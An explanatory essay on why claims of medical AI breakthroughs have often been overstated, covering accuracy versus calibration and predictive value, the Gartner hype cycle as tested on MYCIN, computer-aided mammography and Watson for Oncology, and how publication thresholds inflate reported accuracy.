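# Publication bias and hype in medical AI: why claims of health breakthroughs have repeatedly been overstated

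## What a medical AI claim says, and when it is overstated

Medical AI is software that helps to diagnose, predict, treat or advise. Some of it applies rules written by experts, and some learns patterns from scans, records and text. Researchers have compared such programs with doctors for seventy years. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that simple statistical formulas did better than the average doctor at some diagnostic tasks. In the 1970s and early 1980s a rule-based program called MYCIN outperformed doctors at recommending certain drug treatments. *We can learn from the past in AI/Medicine* (Reiter, 2024) recounts that doctors never widely adopted Meehl's formulas and never used MYCIN in clinical practice.

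The same thing has happened often enough since then that researchers now study it. Developers announce that a machine matches or beats physicians, and the gains for patients arrive late, turn out smaller than expected, or never come. This happens partly because of which studies get published and partly because of how people describe them. To judge whether a claim went too far, we first need to know what the claim was, and "it works" can mean many different things.

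### Five meanings of "it works"

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible cancers on chest scans and announces that it works. The company could mean any of five things, and each needs a different kind of study.

| Claim | Study that could support it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on its own data | Internal validation: a test on held-back patients from the source that supplied the training data | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
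| Accurate elsewhere | External validation: a test of the finished model on patients from other places or later times | The same, plus the match between predicted and actual risk |
| Useful to a clinician | A comparison of clinicians with and without the software | Changed diagnoses, changed treatment |
| Better for patients | A randomised trial | Illness, survival, quality of life |
| Worth its cost | An economic analysis | Cost per year of healthy life gained |

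The sequence has a long history in radiology. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) set out six levels: the technical quality of an image, accuracy, the doctor's thinking, the treatment plan, the patient's outcome, and costs and benefits for society. Fryback and Thornbury argued that success at the lower levels is logically necessary for success at the higher ones but does not guarantee it. The table merges some of their levels and splits accuracy in two, because software that learns from one hospital's data may learn that hospital's peculiarities. A later adaptation for AI, the *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, adds a top level called "local efficacy", because even a system with good evidence at every level below may not do as well in another hospital.

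The chest-scan software could fail at each point. It might do well on scans from the hospital where it was trained and badly on images from another make of scanner. It might be accurate everywhere but flag only what radiologists had already spotted. It might lead doctors to treat more people without improving survival, if the extra cancers it found would never have caused harm. Or it might save lives, but fewer than the hospital could have saved by spending the same money on nurses.

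Most of the published evidence is about technical performance and accuracy. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 AI products that were certified for sale in Europe by March 2023. They found at least one paper for 66% of the products. For 31%, they found evidence of something beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as an effect on diagnosis, treatment, outcomes or cost. Both shares had risen since 2020, from 36% and 18% of a smaller set of 100 products, so the market was maturing. A product without a paper may still have evidence behind it, since European manufacturers must give clinical data to the bodies that certify them, but those data stay private, so a hospital deciding what to buy can't read them.

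### What the accuracy figures measure

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of well people whom it does not flag. Most models produce a probability rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the software flags someone. Lowering the cut-off increases sensitivity but reduces specificity.

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

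The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though women at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

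EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, had a milder version of this problem in practice. By 2011 its average predicted risk for patients in Britain and Ireland was 7.6%, but 2.8% died, even though its AUC had shown no systematic decline over the preceding decade. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the case. Statisticians call the match between predicted and observed risk *calibration*, and a paper that reports only an AUC omits it.

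The 2023 article's title states its argument. Internal validation shows whether a model has merely memorised quirks of its training patients, while external validation shows whether it performs as well elsewhere. But patients, equipment and medical practice differ between hospitals and change over the years, so one good external result shows only how the model performed in one place at one time. When a press release calls a model "validated", it is usually worth asking where and when.

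### Why a 90% accurate test can be wrong 92% of the time it raises an alarm

Suppose 10,000 people, 1% of whom are ill, take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test flags 90 of the 100 ill people and 990 of the 9,900 well people. Of the 1,080 people flagged, 90 are ill, or about 8%.

Now give the same test to a study sample of 10,000 in which half the people are ill. It raises 4,500 true alarms and 500 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. Nothing about the test has changed. The general formula, with *p* for the share of people who are ill, is

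share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

This quantity is the *positive predictive value*, and it moves a long way with *p*:

| Share of people who are ill | True alarms per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 26% | 2,340 | 740 | 76% |
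| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

The lower three rows are close to real conditions. In the sample of 894 women that gave ADNEX its AUC of 0.91, 49% had a malignant tumour. In another study of ovarian tumours, which Van Calster and colleagues describe in the 2023 article, the share was 26% at cancer centres and 10% at other hospitals. If the imaginary test moved from the cancer centres to the other hospitals, the share of its alarms that were correct would fall from three-quarters to half. The second figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while the models in that study had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

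An 8% hit rate can be acceptable, depending on what the alarm leads to. The alarm has raised a person's chance of being ill from 1% to 8%, and only 10 of the 8,920 people without an alarm are ill. If an alarm leads to a second scan, eleven false alarms for each true one may be tolerable. That may not hold for surgery. In describing how to set a cut-off for ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries would choose the more extensive operation at anything from a 5% to a 40% risk of malignancy, with 10% a common recommendation. At 8%, some would operate more extensively and others wouldn't. No accuracy figure can settle that choice, which is why there is no AUC above which a model becomes "useful".

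### Benefit and cost

To find out whether the software helps patients, researchers need to compare those treated with it to similar patients treated without it. In a *randomised trial*, chance decides which patients, clinicians or whole hospitals use the software. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference in health is probably due to the software.

Such trials are slow, and many studies instead measure a *surrogate outcome*, which stands in for benefit, such as the number of lesions found or the time to a diagnosis. Accuracy itself often serves as a surrogate. Radiologists tend to assume that a better diagnosis leads to effective treatment, but the review *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (2026) says this assumption is often invalid. It is safest when earlier trials have proved that treatment helps the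 kind of patient the test finds. Software makes the best announcements when it finds abnormalities that are smaller, earlier or stranger than any treated before, but the assumption is weakest in those cases.

Regulatory clearance doesn't mean that a device has been shown to improve patient outcomes. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and found patient outcomes reported for three. Manufacturers usually need to show only "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) explains.

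Cost is a separate hurdle, because money spent on software can't be spent on anything else. Reiter gives the example of Babyl, a health service in Rwanda that launched with much talk of AI. At its peak it reached a fifth of the population. Over time, he heard less about AI and more about connecting villagers with health workers remotely, and the service has since closed. He tentatively suggests that a poor country may have cheaper ways to improve health than AI.

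### Overstated, false, fraudulent or early

A claim is *overstated* when it is stronger than the evidence for it at the time, whether or not it later proves true. It can go beyond what a study measured, as when a company cites an accuracy study and promises saved lives. It can also generalize from one hospital's data to hospitals in general, or express more certainty than a study of forty patients supports.

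American advertising law has used nearly the same rule for decades. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it, and later evidence does not excuse them. It treats unsubstantiated claims and false claims as separate charges. In 2015 the FTC applied the rule to MelApp and Mole Detective, two phone apps that took a photograph of a mole and rated the risk of melanoma as low, medium or high. It charged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence for their accuracy claims. Those who settled agreed not to claim that a device detects melanoma unless they had evidence from human clinical testing.

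A *false* claim, by contrast, does not match the facts, however good the evidence for it looked. Even a careful trial can give a wrong result by chance, and a claim made on weak evidence can still turn out to be true.

Whether a claim is fraudulent depends on the conduct behind it. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) restates the US rule that misconduct in federally funded health research means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022), the philosopher Kristen Intemann treats the blood-testing company Theranos as a case of fraud because it made up what its technology could do. A claim can be exaggerated without any invention or intent to deceive. Her example is a newspaper headline saying that an experiment "helped stroke patient walk". The experiment was real, but it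 had eighteen patients and its design could test only safety.

A forecast can be wrong without being overstated. If someone predicts that software will read most chest scans within five years, gives reasons and calls it a guess, but it takes fifteen, they were wrong about the timing. The forecast was overstated only if they sounded more certain than their reasons justified, or said the software could already do something they only hoped it would do.

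Two invented cases are difficult for the definition. In the first, the chest-scan company tests its software on sixty patients at a single hospital and announces that it finds cancers better than radiologists do anywhere. Six years later, a large study in several countries proves the company right. By the definition, the announcement was still overstated. This matters because on the day of the announcement nobody could have told it apart from ten others based on sixty patients each, most of which might fail. Hospitals that bought the software because of the announcement were gambling, even though the claim proved true. The FTC often sees little point in pursuing a firm once its claim has proved true, but it does not say that the firm had complied.

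In the other case, a university team reports only that its model detects cancers accurately at twelve hospitals, and no hospital installs it. The project disappoints everyone, but the claim is sound, so a failure to reach patients is not by itself evidence of hype. If the team had written that the model "will transform cancer care", the results from those twelve hospitals would not have been enough to support the claim.

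Intemann raises a harder problem, which is that virtually all scientific claims go beyond their evidence, because science aims to generalise. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and the definition does not remove that value judgement. Reasonable people can differ over whether results from twelve hospitals justify a claim about a thirteenth, but a claim of saved lives that rests on an AUC is much harder to defend. The standard also applies to pessimists, whose exaggerations Intemann calls "alarmism". A critic who declares that a system does nothing for patients, when nobody has run the trial, also goes beyond the evidence.

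Readers can get too favourable a picture even when every published number is correct, and three of the ways this happens are easy to confuse. *Publication bias* affects whole studies. Those with favourable results are published more often or sooner than the rest, so the company's three good hospital tests appear and its five poor ones don't. *Selective reporting* happens within a published study, when researchers report only some of the outcomes, analyses or models they produced. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between these two. *Spin* is wording that makes results look better than they are without changing the numbers. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of it as a way to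 distort science reporting "without actually lying".

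## The hype cycle, tested on expert systems, computer-aided mammography and Watson

When a much-promoted technology disappoints, its defenders often reply that this is normal and that the real benefits come later. They are usually thinking of the *hype cycle*, a chart that Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 at the technology research firm Gartner. If medical AI follows that chart, overstated claims are a passing stage and hospitals only need to wait, but otherwise a disappointing product may simply be a bad one.

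### How Gartner draws the curve

The chart is a single line that shows expectations rising and falling over time. Gartner divides it into five phases:

- *Innovation trigger*: early demonstrations attract publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
- *Peak of inflated expectations*: the publicity produces some success stories and many failures.
- *Trough of disillusionment*: projects fail to deliver, interest fades and some producers go under. Investment continues only if the surviving producers improve their products enough to satisfy their first customers.
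- *Slope of enlightenment*: more organisations work out what the technology is good for, and second- and third-generation products appear.
- *Plateau of productivity*: mainstream adoption takes off and the technology clearly pays.

The hype cycle curve combines two older curves: a bell curve of enthusiasm, which rises and then falls, and an S-curve of performance, which climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The trough is the period after enthusiasm has faded but before performance has picked up.

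The hype cycle reasonably explains how a good technology can look bad for a while, but it assumes that the technology improves. A product that never improves will follow the first half of the curve just as closely, so a buyer can't tell during the decline whether the product will get better.

Fenn first meant the chart to warn buyers against adopting technologies too early. Gartner (2003) later went further, telling its clients to expect most technologies to "inevitably" go through the pattern.

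In interviews for *After Hype*, a book about the business of technology forecasting, Gartner analysts called placing a technology on the hype cycle a "judgment call". Nobody measures the height of the curve. Instead, analysts consult financial forecasts, talk to vendors and customers, look at Google Trends, and then argue. One analyst said that 50 or 60 colleagues might debate a single chart, and described haggling over whether a technology belonged near the bottom of the trough. Another admitted that less experienced colleagues tend to move technologies along the curve every year, sometimes without evidence that more people are using them.

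### Most technologies don't complete the cycle

The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, tried to test the hype cycle by tracking technologies through successive Gartner charts, extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany. Perhaps a fifth went from innovation to excitement to gloom to widespread use. Cloud computing spread without a crash, while carbon nanotubes crashed and have not recovered. Of the technologies that reached the gloom stage, about six in ten never recovered.

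These numbers are rough because they depend on where Gartner's analysts placed each technology on the curve. If analysts move technologies along the curve out of habit, the cycle will look more common than it is. On the other hand, Gartner drops some technologies from its charts, and some of those may have succeeded later without anyone recording it.

Academic researchers have found similar problems with the hype cycle model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found that the data did not fit the model well. van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. They found that the three fields had very different patterns of hype and differed in how well they coped with disappointment.

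For a hospital with a disappointing product, the six-in-ten figure matters more than the shape of the curve. On that estimate, a product that is "only in the trough" has about a 40% chance of recovery. Recovery here means that people start buying again, and the chart doesn't measure whether patients are better off.

The curve is hard to test for two further reasons. It has no deadline, so a supporter can always say that a failed technology is still in the trough. It also leaves open what counts as "the technology". AI in general was exciting in the 1960s, fell out of favour in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, and is now booming. Treated as one technology, it recovered, but many individual AI programs never did. People who can choose between these definitions after the event can make almost any history fit the curve.

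The sociologist Arie Rip called the hype cycle a "folk theory", meaning a belief that is based on some experience and widely accepted but not systematically checked. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, think the label understates the work that goes into such forecasts. The haggling suggests they have a point, but 60 people can argue carefully about where a technology belongs on the curve without checking whether the curve is right.

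### Promises as a way to find money and allies

Sociologists of science have a different account of hype, called the *sociology of expectations*. They study the effects a promise has when someone makes it, whether or not it later comes true. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe how people use visions of the future to gather resources and coordinate work. They argue that this matters most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful and it still needs funding.

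Pollock and Williams quote two other researchers, Geels and Smit, who argue that innovators set their first promises high because they need to attract sponsors, get onto political and technical agendas, and win some protected space in which to develop the idea. Geels and Smit reject the idea that forecasters are simply ignorant or short-sighted.

The process then repeats. A developer makes a broad promise, such as better cancer care. Funders and future users turn it into more specific requirements, perhaps a working system in two hospitals within three years. When the results come in, the developer strengthens, weakens or drops the promise, and they all decide whether to continue.

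Researchers in this field call expectations *performative*, meaning that when people picture a certain future, they invest and act in ways that bring it closer (Nerlich, 2017). The standard example is Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would keep getting more powerful at a steady rate. Chipmakers believed it and funded the research that made it true.

Prophecies seem much less likely to be self-fulfilling in medicine. Investment can pay for better software, but expecting a treatment to suit a patient won't make it do so. Brown and Michael argue more generally that promises meet obstacles when materials don't behave as hoped and professionals aren't impressed.

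Pollock and Williams suggest that forecasts about the distant future are too uncertain for anyone to be held responsible for them, while people can check a short-term claim and punish whoever made it. We should therefore expect the boldest claims to be about the distant future or about things customers can't easily check.

The weakness of this account is that it predicts much less than the hype cycle appears to. Every developer needs money, even those whose products work, so we can't use that need to predict which promises will fail. But the account does suggest looking at who was paying in a particular case, and what they were paying for.

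### MYCIN and INTERNIST-1

In 1970 William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that computers would probably have their main effect by assisting doctors and, in some cases, "largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". Kulikowski (2019), in *Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)*, quotes the passage and notes that Schwartz also foresaw legal, economic and psychological problems. In 1987 Schwartz conceded that the change had not happened. His forecast was wrong, at least about the timing, but hardly overstated, since he had written "probably" and made no claims about any existing program.

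MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, was an *expert system*, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. It recommended drugs for infections and attached a number to its conclusions to show how certain they were.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked the patients. MYCIN and nine human prescribers then chose drugs for them, and eight specialists judged the choices without knowing who had made each one or that one of the prescribers was a computer. The specialists gave MYCIN an acceptability rating of 65%.

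MYCIN's developers found that members of Stanford's medical faculty, judged by the same criteria, generally scored below 75%. Specialists in infectious disease often disagree about the right drug, so nobody could expect a score near 100%. Without the faculty's scores for comparison, a reader would probably have taken MYCIN's 65% as a failure.

The developers concluded that MYCIN's advice was comparable to that of infectious disease experts. Reiter, who was an undergraduate when the news came out, remembers the result as a machine outperforming doctors. The developers' wording suits the evidence better, because the test included only ten patients. If all eight specialists judged every case, the rating rests on 80 judgements, and one patient could have moved it by ten percentage points if the specialists all agreed.

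The blinding made this a fair comparison, and the design was better than that of some much later studies. But it measured only whether specialists approved of a prescription on paper, for one disease. It didn't test whether doctors would use the program or whether using it would improve their patients' health.

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine, whereas MYCIN covered a limited set of diseases. It drew mainly on the knowledge of one senior physician, Jack Myers. For each disease, the program stored how often each finding occurred in patients with the disease and how strongly that finding suggested it. These can differ widely. For example, most people with pneumonia have a cough, but a cough only weakly suggests pneumonia because most people with a cough don't have it.

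The team first tried the prototype on case descriptions published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These cases are a demanding test but not a typical one, because editors choose them for being instructive. Somebody has also already decided which details to write down, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to work out what to ask.

Neither program became part of routine care. Kulikowski gives two main reasons: doctors had little time to answer a computer's questions, and somebody had to keep the stored knowledge up to date as medicine changed. Updating gets harder as a program covers more diseases. Doctors also had to realise they needed help before they would consult the program, so those who were confidently wrong would not use it.

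A reader of Reiter's article adds that MYCIN could not detect when a problem was outside its scope, and would have offered a diagnosis even for a broken dishwasher.

By contrast, computers in much of the world now produce the first report on an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and a cardiologist checks it (Shortliffe, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*). Shortliffe built MYCIN for his doctoral dissertation, so he knows how hard it is to get doctors to consult a program. With electrocardiograms they don't have to, because the report arrives with the tracing, and they can look at the tracing themselves if they doubt the report.

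The history of expert systems fits the first half of the hype cycle. Shortliffe recalls that medical projects helped to set off a boom in expert systems by the early 1980s. Large companies set up AI groups, and newspapers ran front-page stories predicting rapid changes in society, often with health care at the centre. When progress was slow, articles appeared about the failure of expert systems, and research money dried up. Kulikowski blames commercial optimism and a severe underestimate of the cost of maintaining the stored knowledge.

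The second half of the hype cycle, in which a technology recovers after disappointment, fits expert systems badly. INTERNIST-1 became a reference program called QMR, which a company sold from about 1989 until the early 2000s, but most medical expert systems ended up as teaching aids. When Shortliffe reviewed the field in 1991, he judged that its effect on clinical medicine was still to come. Medical AI later revived, but mainly through programs that learn from data, which is a different method, so the revival was not a recovery of expert systems.

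When the label "AI" stopped attracting money, researchers renamed their work, a detail that the sociology of expectations explains and the hype cycle curve leaves out. According to Shortliffe, people who worked on representing knowledge began to develop "ontologies", and people who worked on machine learning met at conferences on "knowledge discovery in databases". Much of the work continued, but researchers needed a different promise to get it funded.

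### Computer-aided mammography

In the 1990s and 2000s, companies sold software that marked possible cancers on mammograms (breast X-rays). They claimed that radiologists who looked again at the marked spots would catch cancers they had missed. This promise was more modest than Schwartz's, since the radiologist still made every decision.

The software was approved based on *reader studies*, in which radiologists interpret past images under test conditions. American insurers then began to pay for its use, and it spread widely. It was already in everyday use when Fenton in 2007 and Lehman in 2015 led large comparisons, and a benefit to patients remained unproven.

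Reader studies can include as many cancers as their designers choose. In screening, cancer is rare, so a much larger share of the software's marks will be false alarms.

Suppose the software marks 90% of the mammograms that show cancer and half of those that don't. Out of 10,000 mammograms, 50 of which show cancer, it would mark 45 correctly and 4,975 wrongly.

Suppose also that the radiologist would have found 42 of the 50 cancers unaided. The software can then help with at most eight. To benefit from it, she has to pick out those few from among almost 5,000 mammograms with false marks. She may trust the marks too much and call healthy women back for further tests, or learn to ignore them and get no benefit from the software.

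Even an extra cancer found is only a surrogate outcome, since it might have been just as treatable at the next screening.

Use of this software rose and stayed high instead of following Gartner's curve. Gartner says investment continues through the trough only if producers improve their products enough to satisfy their customers. That assumes customers lose money on a product that doesn't work. But insurers paid for the use of the software whether or not it found a cancer that the radiologist had missed, so a hospital could make money from it even if its patients didn't benefit.

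A general problem with using the hype cycle in medicine is that Gartner treats wide adoption and real usefulness as arriving together at the plateau. With an accounting program they probably do, because the firm that buys it soon notices whether it saves money. In breast screening, the payer, the software's user and the patient are different parties, and none of them can tell from a single case whether the software helped. Mammography software would have looked like a success if judged only by its adoption.

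The sociology of expectations does better here, since the insurers are just the sort of ally a promise is supposed to win. But it was mostly the payments that kept the software in use. Once a hospital earns money each time it uses a product, the manufacturer no longer needs to keep anyone excited. Hype can help to get a product adopted, and the product can then outlast the hype. (Current AI for breast screening is a newer technology, with randomised trials of its own.)

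### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011, when it beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM later announced plans to use the technology in medicine. According to Reiter, the company invested billions of dollars in medical decision tools. One product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for cancer patients.

Watson's quiz victory was weak evidence that it could help treat cancer. A quiz question has one known correct answer, and contestants find out at once whether they were right. A cancer doctor may have several defensible treatments to choose from, may learn only years later how the patient did, and never learns how the same patient would have done on another treatment.

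IBM's training method did not close that gap, because the company trained Watson on invented cases, in which doctors made up a patient and supplied the treatment they would recommend. Invented patients have no real outcomes, so a program can learn from them only what those doctors would advise, including any habits or mistakes the doctors share. That might still be useful in a hospital without specialists, but the cases contain no evidence of when the specialists are wrong.

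The studies of the product had a similar limit. Researchers mostly measured *agreement*, meaning how often Watson recommended the treatment that a group of doctors had chosen. This doesn't show whether following Watson would help or harm patients. If Watson and the doctors agreed on 90 patients out of 100, for example, the agreement would be 90% whether Watson or the doctors were right about the other ten.

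Complete agreement would be no better evidence of benefit, because a program that always repeats what the doctor has already decided changes nothing for the patients.

The MYCIN study, more than thirty years earlier, had avoided part of this problem. Its judges rated all the prescriptions without knowing which came from the program, rather than treating the human ones as the correct answers. MYCIN could therefore in principle score higher than the people, whereas in an agreement study a machine can at best match them.

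Agreement with experts is much quicker to measure than survival or quality of life, and a high percentage looks good in an announcement. A reader could easily mistake "agrees with experts 90% of the time" for the stronger claim "is right 90% of the time".

IBM also worked with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on a project that was later audited. IBM eventually sold the business. Reiter calls the whole effort a failure and cites two explanations from a retrospective by the journalist Eliza Strickland: the technology didn't fit the way doctors worked, and it didn't address the most important problems in health care. MYCIN had also run into the first problem, and money wasn't the main obstacle in either case.

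Of the three cases, Watson most closely matches the first half of Gartner's curve, with a spectacular trigger, a peak full of announcements and a trough in which IBM gave up. The sociology of expectations also fits, because IBM was a large company with a famous machine and no established medical product, and it needed hospitals as partners before it had evidence to show them. Because IBM was selling a product, its claims were also easier to check than Schwartz's. A hospital that had bought Watson could see within months whether its doctors were using it, while Schwartz could be wrong for seventeen years with little consequence.

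Watson for Oncology never reached the hype cycle's final plateau. Large language models can now discuss cancer treatment far more fluently than Watson could, but they are different systems built by different methods, so their progress doesn't count as Watson's recovery from the trough. If they turn out to help patients, IBM's claims will be no better supported than they were at the time. Watson's failure is also weak evidence that these models will fail.

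## Publication bias: the studies that never appear

Most people who want to know how well medical AI works can't watch it in use, as the hospitals that bought Watson could. They have to rely on published studies, and some studies are never published.

Publication bias can inflate accuracy figures even when nobody cheats or makes a mistake. Chance affects each study's result, and studies with good results are more likely to be published.

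### How a publication threshold inflates accuracy

Suppose many teams each build a program to detect the same disease, and every program has a true accuracy of 75%. Each team tests its program on 50 patients, and the scores differ because some teams happen to get patients who are easier to diagnose. Now suppose that only scores of 80% or more are published, perhaps because journals reject the others or because the teams never write them up.

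To score at least 80%, a program has to get at least 40 of the 50 patients right, when on average it would get 37 or 38. About 26% of the teams manage this by luck, and their average score is about 83%. With 1,000 patients per study, luck mostly averages out, and only about one team in 9,000 would reach 80%.

| Patients per study | Teams that score 80% or more | Average score of those teams |
|---|---|---|
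| 20 | 41% | 84% |
| 50 | 26% | 83% |
| 100 | 15% | 82% |
| 200 | 6% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | just over 80% |

Collecting more papers doesn't remove this bias. If 400 teams run the 50-patient study and about 100 of them publish, a reviewer who averages those papers gets a precise estimate that is too high. The papers also seem to confirm each other, since 100 independent teams all report at least 80%.

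Taken literally, this rule would leave almost no large studies in print, but teams that have spent years collecting data on 1,000 patients probably publish whatever they find. A reader would then see small studies reporting about 83% and large ones reporting about 75%. That looks odd, because programs that learn from data should do better, or at least no worse, with more of it.

The same pattern appears in real research. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, gathered studies that used brain scans to make predictions, such as whether a person had schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease. Studies with more data typically reported lower accuracy. Most were small, with a median of 89 observations across 642 studies. Varoquaux also calculated that if a program's true accuracy is 75% and a team tests it on 100 independent cases, the measured accuracy will be within about 7 percentage points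 of the truth nine times out of ten. On real brain scans the errors were closer to 10 points, partly because the scans in a study often resemble each other, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent cases.

In *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) used data from a 2018 competition in which 49 teams tried to distinguish people with depression from healthy people using brain scans. The teams' programs were 60% to 65% accurate on a large independent test set, whereas many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

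Flint and colleagues trained a program that was 61% accurate and tested it repeatedly on random groups of people. In groups of 20, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, and it reached 70% in about three out of ten groups. In groups of 100, the range narrowed to between 51% and 79%. When they instead trained programs on small groups and tested each on 300 people, they found no systematic overestimate of accuracy. The size of the test group is therefore the number to look for in a paper, and it is often much smaller than the whole dataset.

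Luck lowered the scores in these experiments as often as it raised them. It biases the published results only if teams are more likely to publish the high scores.

Larger studies may also report lower accuracy because they often combine several hospitals, with different scanners and a wider range of patients, which may make the task harder. In that case the small studies' scores could be accurate for their own narrow groups of patients. Varoquaux raises this possibility and notes that very few researchers have tested it, although one study of autism found that combining data from several sites improved predictions. This explanation doesn't apply to the experiment by Flint and colleagues, because they drew their large and small groups from the same pool of people. But their experiment shows only that luck can produce scores like those in the small studies, not how much of the pattern in the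 literature is due to luck.

### Working backwards from the published scores

A reader who knew that teams published only scores of 80% or more could work out that an average of 83% in studies of 50 patients meant a true accuracy of about 75%. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* argues more generally that a very well-informed scientist can in principle still learn from a biased literature. In practice, readers don't know the threshold, which probably differs between journals and between large and small studies.

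Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, try to estimate the true accuracy without knowing the threshold in advance. They assume that when a team has data on *n* patients, the accuracy it measures is

measured accuracy = *A* + *αn*^*β* + *w*.

*A* is the accuracy that programs would reach with unlimited data. *α* and *β* are negative, so the middle term is the loss of accuracy from having too little data, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The last term, *w*, is random. Its average, *ζ*/√*n*, represents *overfitting*, which here means that a team has kept adjusting its program to suit the particular patients in the test. Its spread, *c*/√*n*, represents luck. The team then publishes only if the measured accuracy is above a threshold, which can be lower for larger studies.

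In one simulation, the highest achievable accuracy is 78%. With data from 50 patients, a model's true accuracy is 72%. Overfitting adds 6 points, so the average team measures 78%, and chance typically moves a score about 7 points up or down. If only scores of 80% or more are published, the average published score is 85%.

With 1,000 patients, true accuracy is 77% and overfitting adds only about one point, so the average team measures 79%. If all the large studies appear in print, published accuracy will fall from 85% to 79% as studies get larger, even though true accuracy rises from 72% to 77%.

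Saidi and colleagues work backwards from the published scores. A threshold cuts off the low scores, which raises the average and narrows the spread. They look for the values of *A*, *α*, *β*, *ζ* and *c* that best reproduce the average and spread of the published scores at each study size, using the lowest of these scores as a guide to the threshold. When they tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true curve, their estimate was close to it.

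They then applied the method to published studies that used brain scans to detect three conditions, and compared each estimated ceiling with the result of a large study published later.

| Condition | Estimated ceiling (95% confidence interval) | Size of the later study | Accuracy it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.96) | 85,721 | 0.91 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.81) | 1,100 | 0.80 |
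| Autism | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | 1,026 | 0.75 |

For Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, the large study's result falls within the interval but above the central estimate, even though that estimate is supposed to be an upper limit.

The check fails for autism, where the large study's result was 12 points below the estimated ceiling and outside the interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the program in the large study could be improved. That may be true, but the same explanation could be given for any large study that falls short, so only a result above the interval would count against the method. The correction may also have removed too little of the optimism in the autism literature, or the people in the large study may have been more varied.

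The model assumes that overfitting and a publication threshold explain why larger studies report lower accuracy, and estimates how large those effects would have to be, so it can't show that publication bias exists. It also assumes that all the programs for detecting a condition follow a single curve. Because the model failed one of three checks, I would treat the ceilings as rough guesses, though they are probably still better guesses than the average of the small studies.

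### Funnel plots

Medical researchers have an older method for detecting missing studies. When they combine the results of several studies in a *meta-analysis*, they often draw a *funnel plot*, with a dot for each study. The dot's horizontal position shows the study's result, and its height shows the study's precision. Precise studies should cluster near the true value at the top, while imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides at the bottom, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one of the funnel's bottom corners will be empty.

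*Egger's test* measures asymmetry in a funnel plot by checking whether less precise studies have systematically higher or lower results than more precise ones. A significant result indicates that the plot is lopsided but doesn't show why.

Trigeminal neuralgia causes attacks of severe facial pain, which can return after surgery. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of models that predict whose pain will return. Most of the models used logistic regression, a fairly simple way of learning from data. Their combined AUC was 0.86 on the patients used to build them. The funnel plot was lopsided, with many high AUCs and few low ones, and Egger's test for this asymmetry was highly significant. Tian and colleagues concluded that studies with higher AUCs were more likely to be published.

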